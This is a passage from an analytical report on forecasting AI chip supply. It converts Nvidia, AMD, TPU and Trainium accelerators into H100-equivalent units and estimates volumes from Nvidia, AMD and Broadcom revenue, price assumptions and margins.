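| TPU 8t and 8tx | N3 | 1 | 216 | 6.5 | – | 6.3 |
| TPU 8i | N3 | 2 | 288 | 8.6 | – | 10.1 (or 5.05) |
| TPU 8i Max | N3 | 4 | – | 17.2 | – | 20.2 (or 10.1) |
| Trainium2 | 5 nm | 2 | 96 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
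| Trainium3 | N3 | 2 | 144 | 4.9 | – | 2.5 |
| Trainium4 | – | – | – | about 20 | – | about 7.6 |

Ratings change between announcement and delivery, so each needs a date. Nvidia first announced Rubin with 13 TB/s of memory bandwidth (TweakTown, *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server*). By January 2026 it had raised the figure to 22 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware, and it has since cut it to 19.2 TB/s. It probably made the cut because a slower target lets more of the memory stacks qualify. Each Rubin has eight HBM4 stacks with 2,048 data connections apiece, so 22 TB/s requires about 10.7 gigabits per second on each connection, while 19.2 TB/s requires only 9.4. Chiam and colleagues reported in March that Nvidia wanted about 11 gigabits per second and that memory makers were struggling to reach it at acceptable yields.

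Comparisons made before the cut are now out of date. chuanli11 (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72*, calculated that a Rubin rack had 2.74 times the memory bandwidth of a Blackwell Ultra rack, but the current rating lowers that ratio to 2.4. Rubin's 8-bit speed has changed much less. Lockwood records an early figure of 1.2 exaflops (quintillion operations per second) per rack, or 16.7 petaflops per package, compared with 17.5 petaflops per package now.

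Rubin Ultra's speed is much less certain. Wccftech described the original design, with four compute dies, 1 TB of memory and 100 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic. That is twice the 50 petaflops Nvidia gave for Rubin, so doubling Rubin's 8-bit speed of 17.5 petaflops gives about 35 for Rubin Ultra. If Nvidia has switched to two dies, as Shilov reported in June, a package will be closer to 17.5. A forecast for 2027 should include both cases.

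Product names can also mislead. AMD's MI400 series includes the MI455X, at 40.3 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, and the MI430X, which AMD designed mainly for scientific computing and rates at 9.2. Both have 432 GB of memory. The computing power in a forecast of "500,000 MI400 chips" could differ by a factor of four depending on which chip the analyst means. Most AI orders will presumably be for the MI455X, the chip in AMD's Helios rack.

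Google gives no 8-bit speed per chip for the new TPUs, so a forecaster has to work it out. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists 4-bit speeds of 12.6 petaflops for the 8t and 10.1 for the 8i, and reports that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the 8t's throughput. The 8t's 8-bit speed should therefore be about 6.3 petaflops.

The same halving would put the 8i at about 5 petaflops. But heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports an 8-bit rating of 11.6 exaflops for a pod of 1,152 chips, or 10.1 petaflops per chip. XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8* reaches the same figure from Google's pod rating. Either the 8i is no faster in 4-bit than in 8-bit arithmetic, or one of the two ratings is mislabeled. The pod rating is specifically for 8-bit arithmetic, so 10.1 petaflops is the better central estimate, but the range should extend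 down to 5 until Google publishes a per-chip figure.

Reports also differ on how many memory stacks the 8t has. The count is four in heise online and six in ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Six is almost certainly right, because it gives 36 GB per stack, the same as each of the eight stacks in the 8i. A forecast based on four would underestimate how many stacks Google needs.

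Amazon rated Trainium3 at 2.52 petaflops when it released the chip. For Trainium4, it promised at least three times the 8-bit speed and four times the memory bandwidth. The Trainium4 figures are provisional because they are design targets for a chip Amazon had yet to make.

Vendors also define power differently. The best measure for a fleet is the power of a chip plus its share of the server and other computing equipment. Epoch AI puts Blackwell Ultra servers at 1,944 watts per GPU and adds about 14% for the other equipment, which gives 2.2 kilowatts (kW). The MI355X has the same 1,400-watt chip-level limit as Blackwell Ultra, so with the same overheads it would also need about 2.2 kW. Nvidia's reference design for Rubin uses power-management software to fit 40,000 GPUs into 100 megawatts, or 2.5 kW each. Google put a full Ironwood pod of 9,216 chips at nearly 10 megawatts, or about 1.1 kW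 per chip, but that figure may leave out some equipment that the others include.

### Converting chips to H100e

The conversion is a single division, multiplied by the number of chips:

H100e = units × chip throughput ÷ H100 throughput

Both throughputs must be dense 8-bit figures. For Rubin, 17,500 trillion operations per second divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion is 8.84. Other ratings, such as memory bandwidth and capacity, can be expressed as multiples of the H100's in the same way.

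| Chip | 8-bit calculation | H100e per chip | Bandwidth (H100 = 1) | Memory capacity (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra | 5,000 ÷ 1,979 | 2.53 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Rubin | 17,500 ÷ 1,979 | 8.84 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Rubin Ultra, first design | 35,000 ÷ 1,979 | 17.7 | 9.6 | 12.5 |
| AMD MI355X | 5,000 ÷ 1,979 | 2.53 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| AMD MI455X | 20,100 ÷ 1,979 | 10.2 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Ironwood | 4,610 ÷ 1,979 | 2.33 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
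| TPU 8t and 8tx | 6,300 ÷ 1,979 | 3.18 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| TPU 8i | 10,100 ÷ 1,979 | 5.10 (or 2.55) | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| TPU 8i Max | 20,200 ÷ 1,979 | 10.2 (or 5.10) | 5.1 | – |
| Trainium2 | 1,299 ÷ 1,979 | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Trainium3 | 2,520 ÷ 1,979 | 1.27 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Trainium4 | 7,560 ÷ 1,979 | 3.8 | 5.9 | – |

The 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon disclosed are equivalent to about 920,000 H100e. A planned national AI facility in Japan would have 27,500 Rubin GPUs, equivalent to about 243,000 H100e. That is more than a quarter of the Trainium2 total, with about 2% as many chips.

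Comparing chips by rated speed can mislead if the ratings differ in sparsity or in number format, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. A sparse rating assumes that a fixed share of the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip. This often doubles the rated speed, so H100e uses dense ratings. Nvidia's headline figure of 50 petaflops for Rubin is both sparse and 4-bit, and dividing it by the H100's dense 8-bit speed would give 25 H100e instead of 8.84. Wccftech reports 73.9 petaflops for eight AMD MI350X chips, or about 9.2 each, which appears to be sparse because another of its tables gives about 5 for the same chip. Epoch AI chose 8-bit formats because AI companies now use them widely, and argues that the choice seldom matters since halving the bits usually doubles the speed. The newest chips are exceptions. Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit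 arithmetic, so it is worth only about 4 H100s in a 16-bit unit, such as the one behind the *AI 2027* forecast. The MI455X falls from 10.2 to about 5. Ratings can also differ between 8-bit formats. AMD rates the MI455X at 20.1 petaflops for 8-bit floating-point numbers but only 5 for 8-bit integers, which would make it worth 2.5 H100e.

### What a single number hides

A chip's arithmetic speed limits its performance only when data arrive fast enough. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. For each new token, the chip has to read much of the model from memory, along with stored data about the conversation so far, but it does relatively little arithmetic per byte. Training and the initial processing of a prompt involve far more arithmetic per byte.

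Patel and Singh use a standard formula, the roofline model, to show which limit applies:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

An H100 reaches its peak 8-bit speed at about 590 operations per byte (1,979 ÷ 3.35). Rubin needs about 910, because Nvidia increased its arithmetic speed more than its memory bandwidth. On a task with 300 operations per byte, the H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion operations per second and Rubin about 5,760 trillion, so Rubin is 5.7 times as fast, which is also the ratio of their bandwidths. Above 910 operations per byte, both chips can run at full speed, and Rubin is 8.8 times as fast. For this reason, Epoch AI considers its H100e conversions most accurate for training.

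Google's decision to split its TPU line reflects the same difference. Google designed the 8t for training the largest models and the 8i mainly for running models. The 8i has about 30% more memory bandwidth than the 8t and a third more memory, but its 4-bit speed is lower. The 8i may also count for more in 8-bit H100e, so the H100e ratings don't show which chip is better for which job.

The choice of unit can greatly change a vendor's share of a mixed fleet. Consider one million each of Rubin, the MI355X, Ironwood and Trainium2, all of which are shipping:

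| Unit | Fleet total | Nvidia | AMD | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed | 14.4 million H100e | 62% | 18% | 16% | 5% |
| Memory bandwidth | 37.5 million TB/s | 51% | 21% | 20% | 8% |
| Memory capacity | 864 million GB | 33% | 33% | 22% | 11% |
| Power | 6.7 GW | 37% | 33% | 16% | 13% |

Nvidia has nearly two-thirds of the computing capacity but only a third of the memory. Amazon's share of electrical power is almost three times its share of computing capacity, because Trainium2 is an older chip that does less arithmetic per watt. Google's share of electrical power is the least certain. If an Ironwood chip and its supporting equipment use 1.7 kW instead of 1.1 kW, that share rises from 16% to 23%.

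The shares depend heavily on which generations are in the fleet. If Blackwell Ultra replaces Rubin, Nvidia's share is between 30% and 35% in all four units, because Blackwell Ultra's advantages in speed, bandwidth, memory and power are similar in size. Any one unit therefore describes its share of that fleet fairly well. If Rubin is restored and the MI455X replaces the MI355X, AMD leads with 46% of the 8-bit speed and Nvidia has 40%. A forecaster comparing vendors therefore needs each vendor's generation mix for the same quarter, or a difference in launch dates may look like a lasting difference in market share.

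### Measured performance

Measured speed would be better than rated speed if every chip had a comparable result. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, publishes results that vendors and server makers submit for standard tasks. In its August 2024 round, a server with eight of AMD's MI300X chips ran the language model Llama 2 70B within about 5% of the speed of a server with eight H100s. By its specifications, the MI300X has 32% more 8-bit speed than the H100 and well over 50% more memory bandwidth. The H100e rating therefore overstated the AMD chip's relative speed in this test by about a third.

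This result doesn't justify permanently counting an MI300X as one H100. It covers one model with mid-2024 software, and AMD can improve its software after selling the chips. A new benchmark might then raise the estimated supply for 2024 even though the number of chips hadn't changed.

Benchmark coverage is also too uneven to build a world total. Companies choose which MLPerf tests to enter, and Trainium has been largely absent. SemiAnalysis launched InferenceMAX in October 2025 to test chips frequently with current software, but began with Nvidia and AMD GPUs. Tested systems differ in size, response time and number format, so even two results for the same model may not be comparable. The biggest problem for a forecast is that nobody outside the vendors can test chips that haven't shipped, such as Rubin Ultra and Trainium4.

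Vendors fill this gap with their own projections, which are hard to use. Nvidia projects that Rubin will train a certain type of large model with a quarter as many GPUs as the original Blackwell, which is reasonably close to the 3.5-fold difference in their rated 8-bit speeds. It also claims up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt for running a model. Multiplying Rubin's H100e by that figure would be a mistake, because the projection is for one model with particular input and output lengths, on complete racks, and Nvidia says it may change.

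Rated speeds exist for nearly every chip. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 100 accelerators, cards and systems by the peak speed and peak power that companies have published. It marks the number format of each entry because the formats vary. A forecaster can therefore convert the ratings to one format, which makes them consistent enough to add up. Measured results are more useful as a check on individual chips. If they repeatedly show that one vendor's chips reach a smaller share of their rated speed than other vendors' chips do, a forecaster can report a second, adjusted total and leave the original unchanged.

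### One unit or several

The main advantage of a single unit is that it produces a single total. With H100e, a forecaster can add Trainium2 to Rubin and compare the result with Epoch AI's data back to 2022. Using one unit also makes it harder to choose whichever measure favours a particular vendor or trend. Dense arithmetic speed is the most relevant rating for estimating how much training AI developers can do.

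The case for using more than one unit of measurement has become stronger with Rubin and the MI455X. Developers use much of their computing power to run models for customers, and memory bandwidth often limits how many tokens a chip can produce. Memory capacity matters for supply, since memory makers can run short of HBM before TSMC runs short of wafers. Power determines how many chips a data centre can hold. No single conversion rate can represent all of these, and a forecaster who added them to the H100e formula would have to choose weights that suit some uses and not others.

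The best compromise is to report the total in 8-bit H100e, with total memory bandwidth beside it. A third column should give power when the forecast is compared with data-centre capacity, although several vendors don't publish enough information to calculate it. These columns take little extra work if the ledger lists the number of packages for each chip type. If Nvidia changes Rubin's bandwidth again, the forecaster can correct that rating without changing the volume estimate.

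Reporting memory bandwidth as well as speed matters most for growth rates. Suppose Nvidia sells the same number of packages two years in a row, all Blackwell Ultra in the first year and all Rubin in the second. Its output grows by 250% measured in H100e and by 140% measured by memory bandwidth, while the amount of memory it ships stays the same.

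## Estimating Nvidia and AMD volumes from revenue

A forecaster can estimate Nvidia and AMD chip volumes by dividing each company's quarterly revenue by an average selling price. This works only if the revenue and the price cover the same products, and most of the work goes into making them match.

### From data-centre revenue to packages

For each chip generation, the calculation is:

packages = (data-centre revenue − networking − software and cloud) × the generation's share of the remainder ÷ its average selling price

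Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies this approach to Nvidia's sales since 2022. The quarter that ended in October 2025 is a good example because most of the inputs are public. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* reports data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion, of which $43.0 billion came from computing and $8.2 billion from networking. The estimate excludes the networking revenue because it comes from switches, cables and similar equipment.

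Computing revenue still includes some software and rented cloud capacity, which brought in about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion total in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that hardware accounts for 95 to 99% of computing revenue. At 97%, $41.7 billion of hardware revenue remains.

The next step is to split revenue by chip generation. Hopper earned about $2 billion that quarter, according to VectorShift, which leaves $39.7 billion for Blackwell. About two-thirds of that came from Blackwell Ultra. Epoch AI's price ranges centre on about $43,000 for Blackwell Ultra and $37,000 for the original Blackwell, which implies sales of about 620,000 Blackwell Ultra chips and 360,000 original Blackwell chips. Interpolation then converts the fiscal-quarter figures to calendar quarters.

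Nvidia doesn't publish a regular breakdown of revenue by chip, so Epoch AI takes most chips' shares of revenue from remarks on earnings calls. An error in these shares changes the estimated number of chips more when the chip is cheap. In 2024 Nvidia sold the H20, a weakened Hopper for the Chinese market, for about $12,000, while an H100 cost about $28,000. A billion dollars of revenue represents more than 80,000 H20s but about 35,000 H100s.

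### Why complete servers raise the price per chip

Published prices for the same GPU can differ by a third or more because some include the rest of the server. In one itemised estimate, a server with eight H100s costs 38% more than the eight GPUs alone. For Blackwell, SemiAnalysis puts an NVL72 rack at $3.2 to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, while Jensen Huang said in 2024 that a single GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000.

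The right price is between the two, because Nvidia sells some complete machines and many GPUs that other companies build into servers. A 2023 estimate attributed about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to complete H100 servers. If 28% of such a server's price pays for parts other than GPUs (38 ÷ 138), those parts made up about 6% of revenue. Part of a rack's price also counts as networking revenue, which the forecaster has already subtracted. Dividing computing revenue by the full rack price would therefore give too few GPUs.

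Epoch AI estimates a price of $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU for the original Blackwell in rack form. It adds 10 to 20% for Blackwell Ultra, mostly because of the extra memory, and gets $38,000 to $49,000. Apple reportedly paid $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU for complete racks, but it isn't one of the largest buyers and probably got a smaller discount.

### The check against Nvidia's own counts

Huang's disclosure of unit sales through October 2025, excluding China, allows a direct test of the method.

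| Generation | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's disclosure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |

Rounding could explain the Hopper gap, but the revenue figures are harder to reconcile. Huang gave Hopper revenue as $100 billion, or $25,000 per GPU, while Epoch AI estimates $126 billion from Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 each, $126 billion would mean about 5 million Hoppers, which Huang is unlikely to have rounded down to 4 million. At about $30,000 each, it would mean 4.2 million.

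Some of the extra $26 billion may have come from server parts, software or other chips. Epoch AI counts no sales of the cheaper L40, so any L40 revenue ends up under Hopper, but one analyst expected only $2 to $3 billion of L40 sales in 2023. Epoch AI may also have assigned too little revenue to the older A100 or Blackwell.

The close match between the model's Hopper total and Nvidia's disclosed figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is partly a result of Epoch AI adjusting its price assumptions. Epoch AI's *Changelog* reports that in January 2026 the researchers fixed a bug that had made the model's prices too high. The corrected model gave more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, so they raised their price assumptions slightly, which brought the total almost back to where it had been.

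Blackwell is the better test, and the model's estimate for it was clearly too low. The estimate of 2.54 million packages implies about 5 million dies, while Huang said 6 million, a gap too large to be rounding. Moving revenue from Hopper to Blackwell would close part of it. The 300,000 surplus Hoppers account for about $8 billion, enough for roughly 200,000 Blackwell packages, or a little under half the gap. However, Nvidia's comments on the 2025 revenue split between Hopper and Blackwell were fairly specific, which limits how much a forecaster can move.

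Lower prices could explain the rest. The model's 2.54 million Blackwells imply revenue of about $100 billion, or $39,000 per chip. If the same revenue came from 3 million chips, the average price would be $33,000, at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the original Blackwell. Nvidia may have given larger discounts than analysts believed, or sold more of the cheaper versions that go into ordinary servers. A combination of lower prices and some misallocated revenue seems most likely.

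### The quarter to October 2026

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ended 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion (about 93%) from data centres. Blackwood notes in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (2026) that the company did not give a shipment count or an average price for its Rubin systems.

The networking share of data-centre revenue has to be assumed. It was 16% in the October 2025 quarter and has reached 18% in at least one other. In FactSet's August transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress gave 18% quarterly growth for both networking and the data-centre business as a whole, so the share was roughly stable at that point. A share of 18% leaves $88.2 billion for computing, and subtracting 3% of that for software and cloud leaves $85.6 billion. Each extra percentage point of networking would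 lower the GPU count by only about 1%.

Rubin brought in $20 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Kress had forecast that Rubin would make up about 20% of data-centre revenue, which includes networking, so the $20 billion probably includes networking too. After the same deductions, Rubin GPUs account for $15.9 billion and Blackwell for $69.7 billion.

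Rubin's price is harder to establish. Kress estimated that Nvidia can earn $25 billion per gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Blackwell and $40 billion with Rubin. At 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, Blackwell would bring in $55,000 per GPU, or about $44,000 after deductions, which is close to the middle of Epoch AI's range. Rubin, at 2.5 kilowatts, would bring in about $80,000 after the same deductions. Nvidia also expects a 4.25-gigawatt site for OpenAI to hold about 1.5 million GPUs per generation, or 2.8 kilowatts each, which raises the Rubin estimate to $90,000.

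These estimates are probably high. The $40 billion includes stand-alone processors and Groq chips, which many customers won't buy. The low price of $55,000 in the table below is an assumption that Rubin sells for a little over a quarter more than Blackwell Ultra. The table also treats all Blackwell sales as Blackwell Ultra.

| | Low prices | Central prices | High prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra, per GPU | $38,000 | $43,000 | $49,000 |
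| Rubin, per GPU | $55,000 | $70,000 | $90,000 |
| Blackwell packages | 1.83 million | 1.62 million | 1.42 million |
| Rubin packages | 0.29 million | 0.23 million | 0.18 million |
| Total packages | 2.12 million | 1.85 million | 1.60 million |
| Total H100e | 7.2 million | 6.1 million | 5.2 million |

The low prices give about a third more packages than the high ones. The Blackwell check supports the low-price column, since the model would have matched Nvidia's count in 2025 only if prices had been about 15% lower. But memory has become much more expensive since then, so a large fall in prices is unlikely.

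In the central case, Rubin makes up about an eighth of the packages but a third of the computing power. In April, TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* (2026) projected that Blackwell would supply 71% of Nvidia's high-end GPUs in 2026, with Hopper and Rubin making up the rest. By the October quarter, Blackwell's share was closer to 88%, because Nvidia had sold few Hoppers to China and Rubin had only just started shipping. Recent revenue is a better guide to the mix than a forecast made before Rubin launched.

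Applying the same assumptions to the July quarter, when data-centre revenue was $89.0 billion and Rubin contributed nothing, gives 1.65 million packages and 4.2 million H100e. By the next quarter, revenue had grown 21%, packages 12% and computing power 47%. Interpolating between the two quarters gives about 1.8 million packages and 5.5 million H100e for July to September. This estimate is probably slightly too high, because Rubin shipments began in August and grew towards October.

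Revenue from two other products may inflate the GPU count. Nvidia has begun selling its Vera processor on its own, and it planned to ship Groq racks in volume during the quarter. If these together brought in $3 billion of computing revenue, the GPU count would be about 3.5% too high.

### Separating AMD's accelerators from its processors

AMD's data-centre segment combines Instinct GPUs with EPYC server processors, so a forecaster needs one more step:

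Instinct revenue = data-centre revenue × estimated Instinct share

Epoch AI based its shares for 2024 on two disclosures. AMD earned more than $5 billion from Instinct that year, and quarterly revenue from the MI300 series passed $1 billion for the first time in the second quarter. Epoch AI chose shares that rise over the year and match both the quarterly and annual figures. For 2025 it had to rely on comments about individual products.

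| Quarter | Data-centre revenue ($ billion) | Instinct share | Instinct revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 2.34 | about 30% | about 0.7 |
| Q2 2024 | 2.83 | about 36% | over 1.0 |
| Q3 2024 | 3.55 | about 42% | about 1.5 |
| Q4 2024 | 3.86 | about 47% | about 1.8 |
| Q1 2025 | 3.67 | 35–45% | 1.3–1.7 |
| Q2 2025 | 3.24 | 25–40% | 0.8–1.3 |
| Q3 2025 | 4.34 | 40–53% | 1.7–2.4 |

In the second quarter of 2025, revenue for the whole segment fell by 12%, but the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for Instinct revenue fell by about 30%. New US export rules had blocked the MI308, AMD's chip for China, and demand for the MI325X was weak. A forecaster who assumed that Instinct's share of segment revenue had stayed at its late-2024 level of 47% would have estimated $1.5 billion for the quarter, above the top of Epoch AI's range. Instinct revenue recovered in the third quarter, when the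 MI350 series arrived.

AMD's prices also vary widely. Epoch AI uses $10,000 to $15,000 for the MI300X, for which Microsoft reportedly paid about $10,000, and $25,000 to $30,000 for the MI355X. If all Instinct revenue in the third quarter of 2025 had come from the MI355X, AMD would have sold about 57,000 to 96,000 of them. The 226,000 H100e that AMD shipped the following quarter equal about 89,000 MI355X chips. At those prices, they would be worth $2.2 to $2.7 billion, which plausibly continues the third-quarter recovery.

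Separating AMD's Instinct revenue from its EPYC revenue could be harder in 2026. On Nvidia's August call, Kress said AI agents were accelerating demand for data-centre CPUs. That demand would also help EPYC, so growth in AMD's segment could come largely from CPUs. If the segment had revenue of $8 billion in a quarter, an Instinct share of 35% would mean about 100,000 MI355X chips, and a share of 50% about 145,000. AMD's guidance needs the same split when it covers the whole segment.

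The MI400 series adds uncertainty about the mix of chip generations. At $27,500 each, a billion dollars buys about 36,000 MI355X chips, or 92,000 H100e. If AMD charges twice as much for the MI455X, the same billion buys half as many chips but about 185,000 H100e. A forecaster therefore can't tell from revenue alone how much computing power AMD is adding during the changeover. Comments on the timing of the MI455X ramp matter as much as the revenue guidance, and the forecaster also needs to know whether the revenue includes complete Helios racks.

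OpenAI's 6-gigawatt agreement with AMD gives a rough idea of how many chips AMD could sell. At 2.2 to 2.8 kilowatts per chip, it would require 2.1 to 2.7 million chips. Even spread over several years, that would be far more than the roughly 90,000 chips a quarter AMD was producing at the end of 2025.

### What Nvidia's big revenue claims cover

In November 2025 Kress told analysts that Nvidia had visibility into $500 billion of revenue from Blackwell and Rubin over 2025 and 2026 combined, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia has visibility into $500B in AI chip revenue through 2026*. Fortune (2025) described the same $500 billion as spending over the next 14 months. But Nvidia had already earned around $90 billion from Blackwell GPUs by the end of October, so a forecaster who relied on Fortune's wording would count those chips again as future sales.

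Nvidia later raised the claim to at least $1 trillion through 2027. Dividing that by a Blackwell Ultra price of $43,000 gives 23 million GPUs, which is far too many to add to a forecast. If the total runs from the start of 2025 and includes networking, Nvidia had already earned about $440 billion of it by the end of October 2026. Deducting networking, software and cloud from the remaining $560 billion leaves about $445 billion for GPUs. If Rubin makes up 70% of packages and central price estimates average about $62,000, that would buy about 7 million packages over the next 14 months.

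Kress's wording leaves it unclear whether the original $500 billion figure includes networking, and Nvidia's results don't settle this. Its sales and latest guidance imply Blackwell and Rubin revenue for 2025 and 2026 of about $560 billion with networking and $470 billion without, and the original figure falls between the two.

Newer guidance has largely superseded the trillion-dollar claim. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia now expects revenue to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028 (February 2027 to January 2028), up from the 70% it forecast in August. Together with sales since early 2025, that would bring cumulative Blackwell and Rubin revenue to about $1.25 trillion with networking, or slightly over $1 trillion without.

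Shorter forecasts also need care because quarters can differ in length. Nvidia's guidance of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027 is 12% above the previous quarter's revenue, but the quarter has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Weekly revenue would rise only about 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion.

The same filing summary puts Nvidia's supply commitments at $390 billion, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier. This money goes to suppliers, so dividing it by the price of a GPU would not give the number of GPUs. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72 to 73% in fiscal 2028, so costs would be about 27.5% of revenue. At that ratio, $390 billion of supplies would support about $1.4 trillion in sales, nearly twice the revenue Nvidia expects for the year. The commitments must therefore cover several years or include payments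 for more than components. More expensive memory may also explain some of the increase from the previous quarter.

A few announcements give unit counts, so no price is needed to estimate volume. Amazon's cloud division plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs between the October 2026 quarter and July 2028. That averages 250,000 a quarter, or about 14% of Nvidia's output in the central estimate. These GPUs are already included in Nvidia's total.

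### When prices rise faster than volumes

Nvidia has told investors that it will raise prices in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, partly to cover the cost of memory. Revenue growth will then overstate growth in the number of chips. Even the change in guidance from 70% to 75% may not reflect any extra GPUs, since prices 3% higher than Nvidia assumed in August would be enough to produce it.

The guidance implies total revenue of about $740 billion for fiscal 2028. If data centres keep their 93% share and the deductions stay the same, GPUs would bring in about $550 billion. The next table again assumes that Rubin makes up 70% of packages and compares the result with roughly 7 million packages in fiscal 2027. The price increases are illustrative.

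| Price increase on both generations | Average price | Packages in fiscal 2028 | Change from fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $62,000 | 8.9 million | about +25% |
| 15% | $71,000 | 7.7 million | about +10% |
| One-third | $83,000 | 6.6 million | about −5% |

Revenue grows by 75% in every row, while the number of packages might rise by a quarter or fall slightly. Computing power would still more than double in the last row, because a Rubin is rated at 3.5 times the speed of a Blackwell Ultra. But the amount of HBM Nvidia needs depends largely on the number of packages, because Rubin and Blackwell Ultra carry the same amount of memory.

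Even the top row may be too high, because GPUs could make up a smaller share of revenue. Nvidia expects its processor revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028. It has also begun guaranteeing minimum revenue for some cloud companies in exchange for a share of what they earn above that level, which could eventually bring in billions without selling any chips. The forecaster should subtract both kinds of income before dividing by a GPU price.

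Kress said in August that forecasts from Nvidia's customers pointed to much faster growth than 70%, and that she expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least through the end of fiscal 2028. Nvidia's guidance therefore already reflects what the company expects its suppliers to deliver, including memory and TSMC capacity that other chip designers also want.

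## Estimating Google TPU volumes from Broadcom's accounts

Google doesn't disclose its TPU volumes, so a forecaster has to infer them from Broadcom's revenue. They matter a great deal, because Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly in TPUs. The calculation is:

TPUs = Broadcom's AI revenue × custom-chip share × TPU share of custom chips ÷ average price per TPU

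Broadcom reports its AI revenue every quarter, and its executives usually give the custom-chip share on the earnings call. Outsiders have to estimate how much of the custom-chip revenue comes from TPUs and the average price per TPU, which depends on the mix of generations.

### From AI revenue to spending on TPUs

Broadcom's AI revenue, including networking, was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024, and executives said custom chips made up 65 to 70% of it, or $8 to $8.5 billion. Meta, the only large custom-chip customer besides Google that year, reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom. Epoch AI subtracted this and attributed the remaining $7 to $7.5 billion to Google.

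For fiscal 2025, a 65% share of $20 billion gives Broadcom $13 billion of custom-chip revenue. Epoch AI estimated Google's part in three ways. Google's capital spending rose by about 75% that year, and if its TPU spending grew equally fast, that spending reached $12 to $13 billion. Analysts' estimate of a 90% Google share gives about $12 billion, and other analysts' models give $11 to $13 billion. The analysts work from the same Broadcom accounts, so their agreement is not strong confirmation. Still, an error of $1 billion would change the TPU count by only about 8%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the price.

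### What Google pays for a TPU

No public price list exists for TPUs, so Epoch AI estimates what each generation costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit. The bill of materials has four parts:

- **Logic:** the price of a TSMC wafer (about $20,000 for N3), divided by the number of working dies it yields.
- **Memory:** the chip's HBM capacity multiplied by a price per gigabyte, generally $10 to $20.
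- **Packaging:** a share of a CoWoS wafer, which costs about $12,000 for the version used in TPUs.
- **Auxiliary parts:** power-delivery hardware, the circuit board, assembly and testing.

Gross margin is the share of the selling price left after production costs, so the price follows from:

price = cost ÷ (1 − margin)

A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin. When margins are high, a small change in the margin has a large effect on the price. Raising the margin from 60% to 65% raises the price by 14% and lowers the estimated number of TPUs by an eighth.

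Epoch AI uses a margin of 50 to 65% on custom chips. In early 2024 Tan said that these chips could earn margins similar to the whole company's, then around 75%, but in 2025 Broadcom repeatedly said their margins were lower. UBS estimated 55%. When an analyst suggested 45 to 50% on a call in early 2026, Tan firmly disagreed.

| TPU | Production cost | Price to Google | Median price | Outside estimates |
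|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 | $3,000 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 | $4,000 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 | $8,000–13,000 |

The outside estimates for the older chips all come from one semiconductor research firm and closely match Epoch AI's. The same firm estimated the v7's price at $8,000, while The Information reported $12,000 and another analyst estimated $13,000. Even if the chip cost only $4,600 to make, an $8,000 price would give Broadcom a 43% margin. That margin is below the range Tan rejected, so $8,000 is probably too low.

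Broadcom's recent accounts offer another check on the margin. On the September call, finance chief Amie Thuener first gave the semiconductor segment's gross margin as 76%, then corrected it to 67%, according to StatementDog's transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. The corrected figure is consistent with the company's overall gross profit. Custom chips made up about $12.2 billion of the segment's $20.8 billion revenue. If the rest of the segment had a gross margin of 75% to 80%, custom chips had a margin of about 61% to 58%, which is within Epoch AI's range.

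The segment's margin had been 70% a quarter earlier, and it fell because custom chips became a larger share of revenue. Assuming again that the other products earned 80%, custom chips earned about 57% in the earlier quarter, almost the same as in the later one. The fall therefore doesn't mean that Broadcom was earning less on each TPU.

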